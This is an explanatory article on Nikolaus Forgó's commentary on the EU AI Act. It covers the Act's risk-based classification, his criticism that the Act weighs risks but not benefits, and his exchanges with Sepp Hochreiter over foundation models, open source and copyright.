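# Nikolaus Forgó on the EU AI Act and its risk-based approach

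## Who Nikolaus Forgó is and how the AI Act works

Nikolaus Forgó is professor of technology and intellectual property law at the University of Vienna. Since late 2022 he has commented on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and takes a risk-based approach, which means that the more harm lawmakers presume a use of AI could cause, the heavier the legal duties on those who build and use it. Forgó has co-edited one English commentary on the Act and co-written another, and the Austrian government appointed him to the board that advises it on AI. He also criticizes the Act, mainly because he thinks its drafters concentrated on risks and neglected benefits.

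### Career and public roles

Forgó studied law, philosophy and linguistics in Vienna and Paris. He took his doctorate in 1997 with a dissertation on legal theory, one of the first in Austria available online. He worked at the law faculty of Leibniz Universität Hannover in Germany from 2000 to 2017 and has held his Vienna chair since October 2017. These details come from *We should not be afraid of AI*, an interview with him in Rudolphina, the University of Vienna's magazine. He hosts a podcast, Ars Boni, whose name echoes the Roman definition of law as the art of the good and the fair. The University of Vienna's profile page *Nikolaus Forgó* lists him as the current head of the Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law.

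Much of his work concerns data protection, especially of health data. Since 2018 he has been an expert member of the Austrian Data Protection Council, an advisory body separate from the authority that enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2022 he and the political scientist Barbara Prainsack argued in the journal *Nature Medicine* against paying individuals for their health data. In 2024 they published a critique of the AI Act in the same journal.

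The Austrian government presented its AI Advisory Board on 12 December 2023, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Walter Peissl member of Austria's first Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board* (2023). RTR's *128. Mobilregulierungsdialog Kuenstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a slide deck that the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator presented two days later, lists Forgó among the first members. The board's statute, jusline.at's *§ 20c KOG Künstliche Intelligenz*, provides for eleven members with four-year terms. They inform ministers and the regulator about developments in AI, help them set priorities and contribute to the national AI strategy. They can adopt recommendations, but the statute gives them no power to enforce the AI Act.

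Forgó probably still sits on the board. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, a government page, lists him among the "current members", but the page is undated. A four-year term that began around the start of 2024 would run until about the start of 2028. The board has remained active. FORWIT's *AI Agenda Austria* describes a working group of Austria's research and innovation council that coordinates closely with the board and runs until the end of December 2026.

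### The two commentaries

*The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, published in November 2024, is a legal commentary, a book that explains a statute article by article and that lawyers and judges consult when the wording leaves a question open. Forgó edited it with Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan, a lawyer at Linklaters in Madrid, and Peggy Valcke, a professor at KU Leuven in Belgium. It reprints the full text of the law and has more than eighty contributors, including academics, practising lawyers, judges and regulators. The opinions in each chapter are those of whoever wrote it, and not necessarily Forgó's.

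*The EU AI Act* (Feiler, Forgó and Nebel, 2025) covers the law in 501 pages, with an introductory overview followed by chapters on the individual articles. The publisher aims it at lawyers and at businesses that need practical guidance. The catalogue entries do not credit Forgó with the commentary on any particular article in either book, so neither can be used as evidence of his personal view on a given provision.

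### His statements on the Act

Forgó's earliest known statements on the AI Act date from late 2022, more than a year and a half after the European Commission proposed it.

- **December 2022:** an article on the Act, then still a draft.
- **Late 2022, apparently:** a podcast conversation on the same subject.
- **May 2024:** "New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk without assessing public benefit", with Prainsack, in *Nature Medicine*.
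- **22 May 2024:** slides for a lecture.
- **About June 2024:** the Rudolphina interview. It carries no date, but it advertises a panel on 17 June and mentions the "recent paper" with Prainsack.
- **November 2024:** the commentary with Pehlivan and Valcke, as editor.
- **28 February, almost certainly 2025:** opening remarks at a launch event for that commentary, which the University of Vienna released as a podcast.
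- **October 2025:** the commentary with Feiler and Nebel, as co-author.

He has continued to speak about AI since then. In June 2026, Kronen Zeitung's *Forgó* (2026) announced a podcast episode with his remark that "we" simply do not play in the first league. The episode was about Europe's place in the AI race, not the Act.

All the statements in which Forgó criticises the law in his own name date from before February 2025, when the first duties began to apply. He was therefore judging the law's design, without any record of enforcement.

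### From proposal to law

Preparations for the Act began around 2018. The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, presented its proposal on 21 April 2021, the date on the Austrian Parliament's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates zur Festlegung* (2021). Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. The European Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Wedel, 2024, *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für KI in der EU*). The Council, made up of the member states' governments, also approved it. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

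Most duties under the AI Act apply from dates after its entry into force. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria* calls 2 August 2026 the "original" date for most of the rest, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus.

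### What the Act covers

The law applies to "AI systems". Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. RTR's *FAQ* explains that the word "infers" is important because lawmakers did not want to cover simpler software that only carries out rules written by people.

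That line is hard to draw. Christiane Wendehorst (2024), in *Die neue KI-Verordnung der EU*, finds almost everything about the definition unclear. Wendehorst is a professor of civil law and deputy head of Forgó's department, though her views are her own. She has proposed, with AI experts, looking at three factors: how far data or accumulated experience shaped the system, how much it optimises or searches for a goal while it runs, and how much discretion the task leaves because nobody has specified it formally. The Commission has since issued guidelines on the definition.

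The Act refers throughout to providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, and deployers, who use a system in their work. In the European Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that uses it to screen applicants is the deployer. People who use AI privately are not deployers. A company outside the EU falls under the Act if it places a system on the EU market. The Act does not cover systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or research and prototyping before release.

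### The four levels

In the Rudolphina interview, Forgó describes the Act as a law with four levels of risk, as most introductions do. Diagrams usually show these levels as a pyramid, with banned uses at the top.

| Level | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring of individuals | Ban |
| High | Software that filters job applications | Permission under strict duties |
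| Limited | A chatbot | Duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Unlocking a phone with one's face | Almost no duties under the Act |

The Act classifies a system more by its purpose than by its technology, as face recognition shows. When a phone compares its owner's face with one stored image, the Commission sees no significant risk to fundamental rights. Picking a face out of a crowd can use similar technology, but it affects everyone who walks past the camera, and a small error rate can make suspects of many innocent people. The Act therefore regulates that use strictly and in some cases prohibits it.

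Most of the Act deals with high-risk systems, and a system can enter this class in two ways. If existing product law requires an outside body to assess the safety of a product, such as a medical device or a machine, then AI that is the product or a safety component of it automatically counts as high-risk. A system can also qualify through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The Commission can add or remove individual uses within those areas under certain conditions. Wendehorst points out that it cannot change the eight areas themselves by this procedure, so covering a danger in an entirely new field would require new legislation.

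Not every system listed in Annex III is high-risk, however. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Wendehorst gives the example of a general search tool for a legal database. Annex III covers AI that helps courts research and apply the law, but when a court uses this tool, the search is only preparatory and somewhat removed from the judgment. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies, and must document the assessment and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

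### What the pyramid leaves out

The pyramid simplifies the structure of the law. Wendehorst counts six levels instead of the usual four because she includes two groups of general-purpose AI models. Her levels can also overlap, unlike the layers of a pyramid. For example, a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants would be a high-risk system, and its provider would also have to make sure that applicants know they are talking to a machine. Article 4, as adopted, requires providers and deployers to make sure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, whatever the level of risk, so even the bottom layer carries some duties.

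General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, are the hardest to classify by purpose because they can perform many different tasks and other companies can build them into many different systems. The Act therefore has separate rules for the providers of these models, with additional duties for models that pose "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps used to measure the scale of training.

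### A product-safety law

Wendehorst sees the Act's structure as classic product-safety law, the kind the EU has long applied to machinery, medical devices and toys. The Commission also ties its classification method to existing product-safety legislation. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, likewise reads the Act as product-safety law in *The AI Act* (2025), but sees "major flaws" in the result.

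Product-safety law applies mainly before anything has gone wrong. Legislators set essential requirements, and the manufacturer has to show that its product meets them before selling it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must set up risk management, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It then demonstrates compliance through a conformity assessment. For some systems an independent body has to carry out the assessment; otherwise the provider does it itself. A substantial change to the system or its purpose requires a new assessment. Once the system is in use, the provider must report serious incidents and correct faults. A national market surveillance authority oversees this and checks whether AI systems on sale or in use comply with the Act.

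European standards bodies write most of the technical detail, in harmonised standards outside the Act. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Like the use of standards, the risk-based approach has precedent in EU law, which already sorts medical devices into risk classes.

One reason for choosing this model for AI is the single market. Article 1 lists the market's functioning among the Act's aims, and with uniform product rules a company doesn't have to satisfy a different law in each member state. The Commission also cites the opacity of some AI systems. A rejected applicant can hardly tell whether software discriminated against her. If the provider had to test the system and keep records from the start, an authority can examine the test results and records when someone suspects discrimination.

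The Act extends the idea of product risk beyond physical injury to fundamental rights, which Wendehorst calls unique in product-safety law. An AI system may discriminate against people, manipulate them or place them under constant surveillance. AlgorithmWatch mentions car insurers whose automated calculations produce different premiums for customers with almost identical profiles. The Act also puts duties on deployers, whereas traditional product-safety law protects users without putting duties on them.

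The AI Act differs from the GDPR most clearly for the people affected. The GDPR governs the use of personal data and gives people rights they can exercise themselves. They can demand to see their data, have errors corrected, have data deleted in some cases, and claim compensation for damage. The AI Act mostly creates duties that companies owe to authorities. Individual rights were added only during the negotiations, and Wendehorst describes them as very limited.

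Suppose an employer turns down an applicant after software has ranked her CV. Under the GDPR, she can ask the employer for the data it holds about her. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, she can ask for a clear explanation if the employer used the software's output for a decision with legal effects, and she can complain to a market surveillance authority. The Act gives her no claim to damages, so she has to rely on product liability law or national law for that. She can complain only if there is an office to receive the complaint, and Austria's government was still negotiating over one in November 2026, according to News.at's *Pröll* (2026).

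## What he criticises in the risk classification

Forgó (2022) discussed the Commission's draft in *Zur Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz, auch in der Strafverfolgung*, a six-page article in a German criminology journal. In the abstract, he criticises the draft for depending on ethical assumptions about conflicts between fundamental rights and hiding them behind a complicated system of norms, exceptions and counter-exceptions. He does not object there to any particular ban or permission.

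About eighteen months later, he made a similar point in the Rudolphina interview. He said the four levels of risk rest on assumptions about the future and on ethical beliefs that have not always been broadly discussed. He gave live facial recognition as an example.

### Live facial recognition

Article 5 of the AI Act bans "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. This is software that recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, without their active involvement and without significant delay. Forgó summarises the rule as "We do not want this in Europe, unless we need it." The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the article in full.

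The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when every part of that description is met. If a shop uses such software on its own behalf to detect thieves, the rules for high-risk systems apply instead of the ban.

There are three exceptions. Police may use the technology where it is strictly necessary to:

- search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
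- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- find or identify a suspect in a serious crime that appears in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police could search for a suspected armed robber through the cameras in a railway station, but not for a pickpocket, because pickpocketing is not on the list of offences. The exceptions do not apply automatically, so the country must first have passed a law that allows this use. The police must also have assessed the effects on fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must then find the search necessary and proportionate, and limit when, where and to whom it applies. Under the Commission's guidelines, two competent people must separately check any match before it can lead to an arrest.

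Some of these conditions have exceptions too. In an emergency the police can start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours, and they can register the system later. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The final text therefore has the same layers that Forgó complained about in the draft.

Commentators disagree about whether the layers are a fault. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks lawmakers designed the overlapping requirements to keep such searches extremely rare. Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, call the exceptions vague and the safeguards insufficient. Forgó sees good arguments for and against allowing the technology, but complains that the discussion reached only a few experts.

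Forgó is not quite right when he says that the first answer to live facial recognition was a clear no, followed by a long debate about whether to keep it. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) recounts that the Commission's original proposal banned only certain systems of this kind. Slides from the Council of the European Union on that proposal listed live identification separately from three "absolute" prohibitions. The clear no came from the European Parliament, which voted in June 2023 for a ban without exceptions. It later considered accepting limited uses in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*.

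The EU's data protection bodies and its Economic and Social Committee also took part in the debate, as did campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and Access Now, and the adopted law contains more prohibitions than the proposal did. But these participants are mostly specialist organisations, so their involvement does not show that the wider public discussed where the limits should be.

One possible reply is that the drafters did not invent the values behind the bans. Iris Eisenberger, professor of innovation and public law at the University of Vienna, gives the example of a system that uses only citizenship or place of residence to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The Act prohibits it because it conflicts with the presumption of innocence. Her article, *Regulating AI* (2024), appeared in the same university magazine as Forgó's interview.

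That reply works better for some rules than for others. The presumption of innocence can explain why a state may not treat people as criminals because of their address, but not why a four-year maximum sentence justifies scanning a crowd and a three-year one does not. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that such choices are unavoidable because concepts such as dignity, privacy and fairness are ambiguous. Someone has to decide how to interpret them, how to measure a threat to them and how much risk is acceptable. The Act leaves some of these decisions to standards bodies and to companies that assess their own systems, so on their account the problem Forgó raises continued after the Parliament voted. Orwat and colleagues want further political processes to give these choices democratic legitimacy.

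### Risk without benefit

Forgó's best-known objection is that the Act takes account of AI's potential harms but not its potential benefits. He and Barbara Prainsack made it in *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk without assessing public benefit* (2024), a three-page article that went online five days after the Parliament approved the law. They warn in the abstract that the Act could hinder new technology and also fail to protect the public. In the interview, Forgó added that lawmakers should have thought more about how AI could serve the common good and not only the interests of major companies.

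Forgó illustrates one benefit of AI with the example of a patient who has a nasty cough. Nine out of ten such coughs are harmless. A doctor who sends everyone home will miss the one serious case, while a doctor who X-rays everyone exposes nine people to radiation unnecessarily. Patients have to trust the doctor's judgment without knowing how willing the doctor is to take risks. Forgó imagines an AI system that each patient could set to their own attitude to risk, and he considers this gain in autonomy one of AI's greatest potentials.

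He does not put numbers on the trade-off, but a simple calculation shows why the patient's attitude matters. If an X-ray always finds the serious illness, then for every ten patients, X-raying all of them means nine needless X-rays, and X-raying none means one missed case. An X-ray is therefore worth it only for a patient who considers a missed case more than nine times as bad as a needless X-ray, so someone who considers it fifty times as bad should have the X-ray, and someone who considers it five times as bad should not.

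More generally, if *p* is the chance that the cough is serious, the X-ray is worthwhile when a missed case is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a needless X-ray. If the software estimated from the symptoms that this patient's chance was one in two, the threshold would fall from nine to one, while at one in a hundred it would rise to 99. AI could thus help by estimating the chance better and by applying the patient's own weights instead of the doctor's.

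The Act's definition of risk leaves out this kind of gain. Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An illness missed because nobody used the software is also a harm, but the software did not cause it, so a regulator who looks only at the dangers of using a system will overlook such harms.

Other law fills part of the gap. Software that recommends an X-ray would probably count as a medical device, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation allows a device only if its risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients. The AI Act would add its high-risk duties if an outside body has to assess the device, but it would not forbid Forgó's system. The medical test is narrower than the one he wants, because it concerns patients, while the paper's title refers to public benefit. It also does not apply to software for hiring or policing.

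The AI Act itself also considers benefits in several places:

- **Changes to Annex III:** when the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, Article 7 tells it to take into account the likely benefit to individuals, groups and society at large.
- **Test environments:** member states must set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. Developers of certain systems in the public interest, for example to detect disease, may reuse personal data there under strict conditions.
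- **Urgent public needs:** an authority can allow a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health.
- **Live facial recognition:** before allowing a search, the judge or authority must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if the police did not use the system.

The abstract's claim that the Act focuses on risk "without considering benefits" is therefore too strong. The last item is awkward for Forgó, since his example of unexamined ethics is a rule that contains an explicit weighing of both sides. A narrower version of the objection is correct, because once a use is on the high-risk list, a provider cannot get lighter duties by showing that its system does a lot of good. The test in Article 6(3) is only whether the system poses a significant risk. A hiring tool that finds overlooked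 candidates faces the same requirements as one that only saves a company money.

The focus on risk can also be read as a concession to AI's expected benefits. In *The AI Act: A realpolitik compromise and the need to look forward*, Alessandro Mantelero (2025) compares the Act with the early legal treatment of steam power and internet providers. In both cases, he argues, the law tolerated some damage while the technology was young in return for later gains. On this reading, the Act regulates only the more dangerous uses because lawmakers expected AI as a whole to be useful. Mantelero does not think this makes it a good law, and he would have preferred guiding principles written specifically for AI.

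Eisenberger is more worried about too little control than about lost opportunities. She asks why a Viennese sausage stand has to meet more requirements than a technological experiment worth billions, which companies could release to millions of people without any external quality check. She concedes that the Act is overwhelming, imposes expensive tasks on industry and gives individuals little power to enforce their rights, but she considers it much better than its reputation. She argues that people who want to keep their rights in a liberal democracy have to accept that this takes money and time.

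Recent scholars mostly keep the risk-based approach and try to add to it. Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance*, support the Act but say it misses "soft impacts", such as the way generative AI unsettles the idea of authorship. These changes can be good, bad or both, and are hard to measure. Marchiori and colleagues do not think regulation is always the right response, and also suggest public debate and new institutions.

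In *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) come closer to Forgó and Prainsack's view. They point out that a less risky technology is not necessarily socially beneficial. They propose happiness as a third goal of EU policy, alongside rights and innovation. Companies that want public subsidies would have to predict measurable benefits and be accountable for the results. This would place an additional burden on industry. Forgó and Prainsack warn in their abstract that ignoring benefits could hold technology back, but requiring companies to prove benefits could also do so.

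### A legal database and a second Cambridge Analytica

Forgó has also questioned where the line between high-risk and other systems runs. His slides for a lecture on 22 May 2024, *KI* (Forgó, 2024), quote point 8 of Annex III, which covers justice and elections. After the half on justice, he asks whether RDB, an Austrian legal database, is a high-risk system. After the half on elections, he asks whether "Cambridge Analytica II" would not be one. The slides don't answer either question.

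Read literally, the half on justice could cover any clever search function in a database that judges use, since it includes AI that helps them research the law. It does not cover the same function when only private lawyers use it, because the rule concerns courts and similar bodies. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies.

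A database that judges use can still be exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3), as Wendehorst's example of a general search tool shows. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four grounds for exemption, including "a narrow procedural task" and preparation for an assessment. Recital 61, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, also excludes purely administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments, from the high-risk class. Neither text defines exactly where legal research stops being preparatory.

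The Commission tried to answer that two years after Forgó's lecture, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* distinguish three kinds of tool:

| Tool for judges | Classification in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Search by keyword or general area of law | Outside point 8 |
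| Case-law database with natural-language search and summaries | Within point 8, but exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Tool that analyses the facts of a case, selects the relevant law and suggests how it applies | High-risk, with no exemption |

On this reading, RDB would not be high-risk as a searchable database, but if its owner added an assistant that read a judge's case file and proposed how to apply the law, that assistant would be high-risk. The distinction seems sensible, since a bad suggestion about the outcome can do more damage than a bad list of search results. Forgó's question was fair in 2024, when providers had only the general wording to go by.

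His second question, about Cambridge Analytica, is harder to dismiss. The British consultancy used data from millions of Facebook users to profile voters and target political advertising, and worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Point 8 covers AI meant to influence elections or voting behaviour, but it excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign. Recital 62 repeats that exclusion, although one reason it gives for the rule is protection against outside interference in elections.

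If a successor used AI to choose which voters saw which advertisement, the draft guidelines would treat the system as high-risk. They note that such systems often profile people, which rules out an exemption. It is less clear whether a system is high-risk if a firm uses it only to analyse voters and gives the findings to campaign staff, because voters never see that output. The ban on exempting systems that profile people may not make it high-risk either, because the ban applies only to systems that Annex III covers.

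The draft guidelines also exclude AI that writes slogans for a party to review and distribute. A campaign could therefore buy one tool to analyse voters and another to write the messages, then let its staff decide who receives them. Each tool might fall outside the high-risk class, although together they would do much of what made Cambridge Analytica notorious. If one company sold the tools as a single system, an authority would have a stronger case for classifying it as high-risk. In an example about courts, the Commission says that a provider must assess connected functions together.

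The European Partnership for Democracy identifies the same weakness in *Intentionality Unlocked*, its analysis of the draft. It welcomes the guidelines as broader than expected, but asks the Commission to cover "Cambridge Analytica-style" analysis whenever the results feed directly into attempts to influence voters. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026. The high-risk rules for Annex III will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. Data protection law and the EU's separate regulation on political advertising also restrict such campaigns, so systems outside the high-risk class still face some legal limits.

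### Military AI

The largest exclusion Forgó has criticised is that of military AI. In a late 2022 podcast, transcribed in the University of Vienna's *Transkript des Audimax Podcasts mit Anke Obendiek und Nikolaus Forgó*, he invited listeners who wanted to sleep badly to imagine an American AI and a Chinese AI negotiating over the use of nuclear weapons in a conflict about Taiwan. He wanted Europe to have some kind of answer to that. He said that so far it had a very long draft regulation whose second article, if he remembered correctly, excluded military purposes. He commented that one can do it that way, but one doesn't have to.

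There are legal reasons for excluding military AI from the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* refers to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and to the special rules for common defence policy. It calls public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI. Nuclear strategy would have been out of place in a law on product safety in the single market, and Forgó did not say that the Act should have regulated it. When asked what kind of response he meant, he named military, strategic, technical and political measures. Eisenberger, who defends the Act, also lists war technology among the dangers it does too little to protect against.

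The exclusion in the adopted law also covers national security, so it affects the facial recognition rules. Police who use facial recognition software to search a crowd for a robber must meet all the conditions of Article 5, but an intelligence service that uses the same software solely for national security falls outside the Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and ordinary public security are hard to tell apart in practice. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's guidelines call for a narrow reading of the exclusions.

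## His answer to Sepp Hochreiter on general-purpose models, open source and copyright

Forgó gave his lecture on 22 May 2024, the day after the Council approved the AI Act. He organised it around the complaints of Sepp Hochreiter, who heads the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University in Linz. As a student in Munich in the 1990s, Hochreiter developed the concept behind an early generation of Alphabet, Apple and Amazon AI models, according to The Japan Times (2025). He also founded NXAI, a start-up that aims to build a competitive European language model, so he has both a commercial and a scientific interest in the law.

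Forgó lists three complaints from Hochreiter, who thinks that the definition of AI has gone "completely wrong", that the Act treats foundation models as a risk even when they are open source, and that it stops his own model from competing with OpenAI's. OpenAI's models are already on the market, which his may no longer enter from 2025. The slides are notes without the spoken text, so any irony in them is a matter of interpretation. Forgó begins with "Grumpy Old Man. Grumpy Old Men." The plural probably includes himself, since he agrees with some of what Hochreiter says.

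### The definition of AI

Hochreiter was still making the first complaint two years later, in an interview with Judex (2026), *KI-Forscher Hochreiter*. He said the Act defines AI as something that produces an output from an input through complex calculations, a definition that also fits the sine function. He had exchanged many emails with members of the European Parliament in the law's early days, and he said they had no idea what AI was. He conceded that AI is very hard to define. He is not against regulation, and compares AI to cars, which would cause many accidents without rules.

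Forgó seems to share the complaint. He sets out Article 3(1), follows it with three question marks, then sums up an AI system as anything that does anything, adding "not rule-based" in brackets. Applying each part of the definition to the sine key on a pocket calculator shows how much depends on the words "not rule-based".

| Part of the definition | What it requires | The sine key |
|---|---|---|
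| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software | Meets it |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Works with some independence from people | Doubtful |
| May adapt after deployment | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional | Irrelevant |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has a goal, whether programmed or learned | Arguably meets it |
| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Does more than carry out rules that people wrote | Fails |
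| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Produces some such output | Doubtful |
| Can influence its surroundings | Affects something physical or virtual | Meets it if connected to a machine |

Inference is the only criterion the sine function clearly fails, and Hochreiter's summary leaves it out. His example is still better than it looks, because a trained neural network is usually also a fixed mathematical function and calculates an answer much as the calculator does. The difference is that nobody wrote the network's rules by hand.

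The Commission took roughly this view in its February 2025 guidelines on the definition. They relate the words "infers how" mainly to the phase in which developers build the system. They exclude basic data processing, classical heuristics such as those in older chess programs, simple predictions from an average, and some long-established methods of mathematical optimisation. The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression in that last group, though it admits that such models can infer. This is awkward because many banks use logistic regression to calculate credit scores, and credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list. A bank could read the guidelines as an exemption, but they do not bind the courts.

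Forgó's bracket is also slightly too simple, because Recital 12 includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". A medical expert system that draws its own conclusions from facts and rules supplied by doctors can therefore count as AI.

The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) objected to the Parliament's definition of AI in its *Pressemitteilung zur Abstimmung zum AI Act im Europäischen Parlament* (2023), even though it acknowledged that the wording matched the OECD's internationally recognised definition. Still, a broad definition does less harm in this law than in many others, because most AI systems fall into the lowest risk class, which imposes almost no duties. The definition matters most for simple statistical software in sensitive fields such as lending and hiring.

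### A European rival to OpenAI

The complaint about competition is wrong if taken literally, because the Act does not forbid anyone to release a new general-purpose model. Under Article 111(3), providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer models must comply from the start.

Hochreiter has a point about unequal treatment, since established companies got two extra years for their existing models. But successor models get no grace period, and the rule favours older European models just as much. These include Hochreiter's own model. Hannover Messe's *A large language model from Europe for the world* (2024) announced the release of NXAI's xLSTM 7B in December 2024, with a pre-trained version available for others to adapt.

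Forgó does not discuss these dates on his slides. He answers that Hochreiter's complaint is about intellectual property and data protection, not the AI Act. He first goes back to 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, then the incoming Commission president, wrote that it might be too late to replicate "hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies. He presumably wants to show that Europe was behind before anyone had drafted the Act.

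He then turns to OpenAI's training data. Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer at the time, had said that OpenAI trained its video generator Sora on publicly available or licensed data. Asked about YouTube videos, she said she was not sure. Forgó's next slide reads, in translation, "Whoever starts running later has to run faster than the leader." He seems to mean that OpenAI gained its lead without checking its sources too closely, and that a European latecomer now has to catch up while following the rules.

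### Copyright and training data

Training a model normally involves copying works, which requires permission unless an exception applies. The EU's copyright directive of 2019 contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works or data. Forgó quotes the Austrian version, § 42h of the Copyright Act:

- **Research:** research and cultural heritage institutions may copy works to which they have lawful access in order to analyse them for scientific or artistic research. Individual researchers may do so for non-commercial purposes.
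- **Everyone else:** anyone with lawful access may copy works for analysis, but not if the owner has expressly prohibited it. For works on the open internet, the owner can do this in a machine-readable form.

This second exception is weak if many owners opt out. Forgó gives the example of the legal publisher LexisNexis, which forbids customers to use its content for text and data mining or upload it to other companies' AI tools. Hochreiter's university institute could still analyse that material for research if it had lawful access, because under the directive a contract cannot override the research exception. NXAI, as a company, would need a licence. If the institute trained a model and handed it to NXAI, a court might have to decide whether the copying had served research.

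Forgó contrasts this with Japan. Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act allows copying for data analysis, including by companies, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the work itself and the copying does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Unlike in Europe, owners have no general right to opt out. A Japanese start-up can therefore train on much material that an Austrian one would have to license. Forgó also quotes a commentator who thought the exception could have been drafted more clearly.

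Copyright is therefore a real obstacle, but the AI Act has more to do with it than Forgó's answer suggests. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires a public summary of the training content. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and Forgó puts three exclamation marks after his mention of the template.

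Recital 106 extends the copyright duty to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever it was trained. If this works, an American company can no longer gain an advantage in Europe by training a model in Texas and ignoring European opt-outs. This part of the Act should help Hochreiter. But it cannot undo past training, because the Commission does not expect providers of older models to retrain them where that is impossible or disproportionate.

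Money may matter more than either law. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, blames Europe's lag on a lack of capital and a fragmented market. He is a critic of the AI Act, which he has called a "dog's dinner". NXAI's plan to raise 100 million dollars within the year, described in brutkasten's *Hochreiter-Startup NXAI*, fits his explanation.

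The cost of complying looks small by comparison. In a Verfassungsblog article (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, estimated it at about 1% of development costs for models below the level of GPT-4 and Gemini. At a Science Media Center briefing (2024), he said the costs were typically no problem for start-ups that develop advanced foundation models, but a considerable hurdle for smaller firms, especially with high-risk systems. The burden may therefore fall more on the companies that use a model like Hochreiter's than on the company that builds it.

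### How foundation models came under the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament wanted to put duties on the developers of foundation models. Hochreiter supported *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, an appeal against the plan by LAION, a network that publishes open AI datasets and models.

The letter contains the strongest case for his complaint about open source. Its signatories welcome regulation, but warn that treating every foundation model as high-risk could make open development in Europe impossible. Outsiders can audit an open model for faults. Small companies can build on it without depending on a few large suppliers, and hospitals or public offices can run it without sending confidential data to anyone else. If the rules were too demanding for open projects, only big firms could afford to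 comply, and Europe would depend on foreign technology. The signatories ask for duties proportionate to actual risk, exemptions where appropriate, and public supercomputers for research.

France, Germany and Italy also resisted. In a joint paper that Forgó dates to 21 November 2023, they opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". He also cites a report on fears that the Act could kill Mistral, the French start-up, and an open letter that called writing rules for generative AI into law bureaucratic and ineffective. Alongside these objections, he gives his audience a reason for binding rules by quoting a description of a Mistral model as "unmoderated", with no controls against harmful or illegal output.

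Others thought self-regulation was the greater danger. TU Wien CAIML, the AI centre of Vienna's technical university, published a statement warning that self-regulation would leave a few powerful companies to supervise themselves, and that this had already failed with social media.

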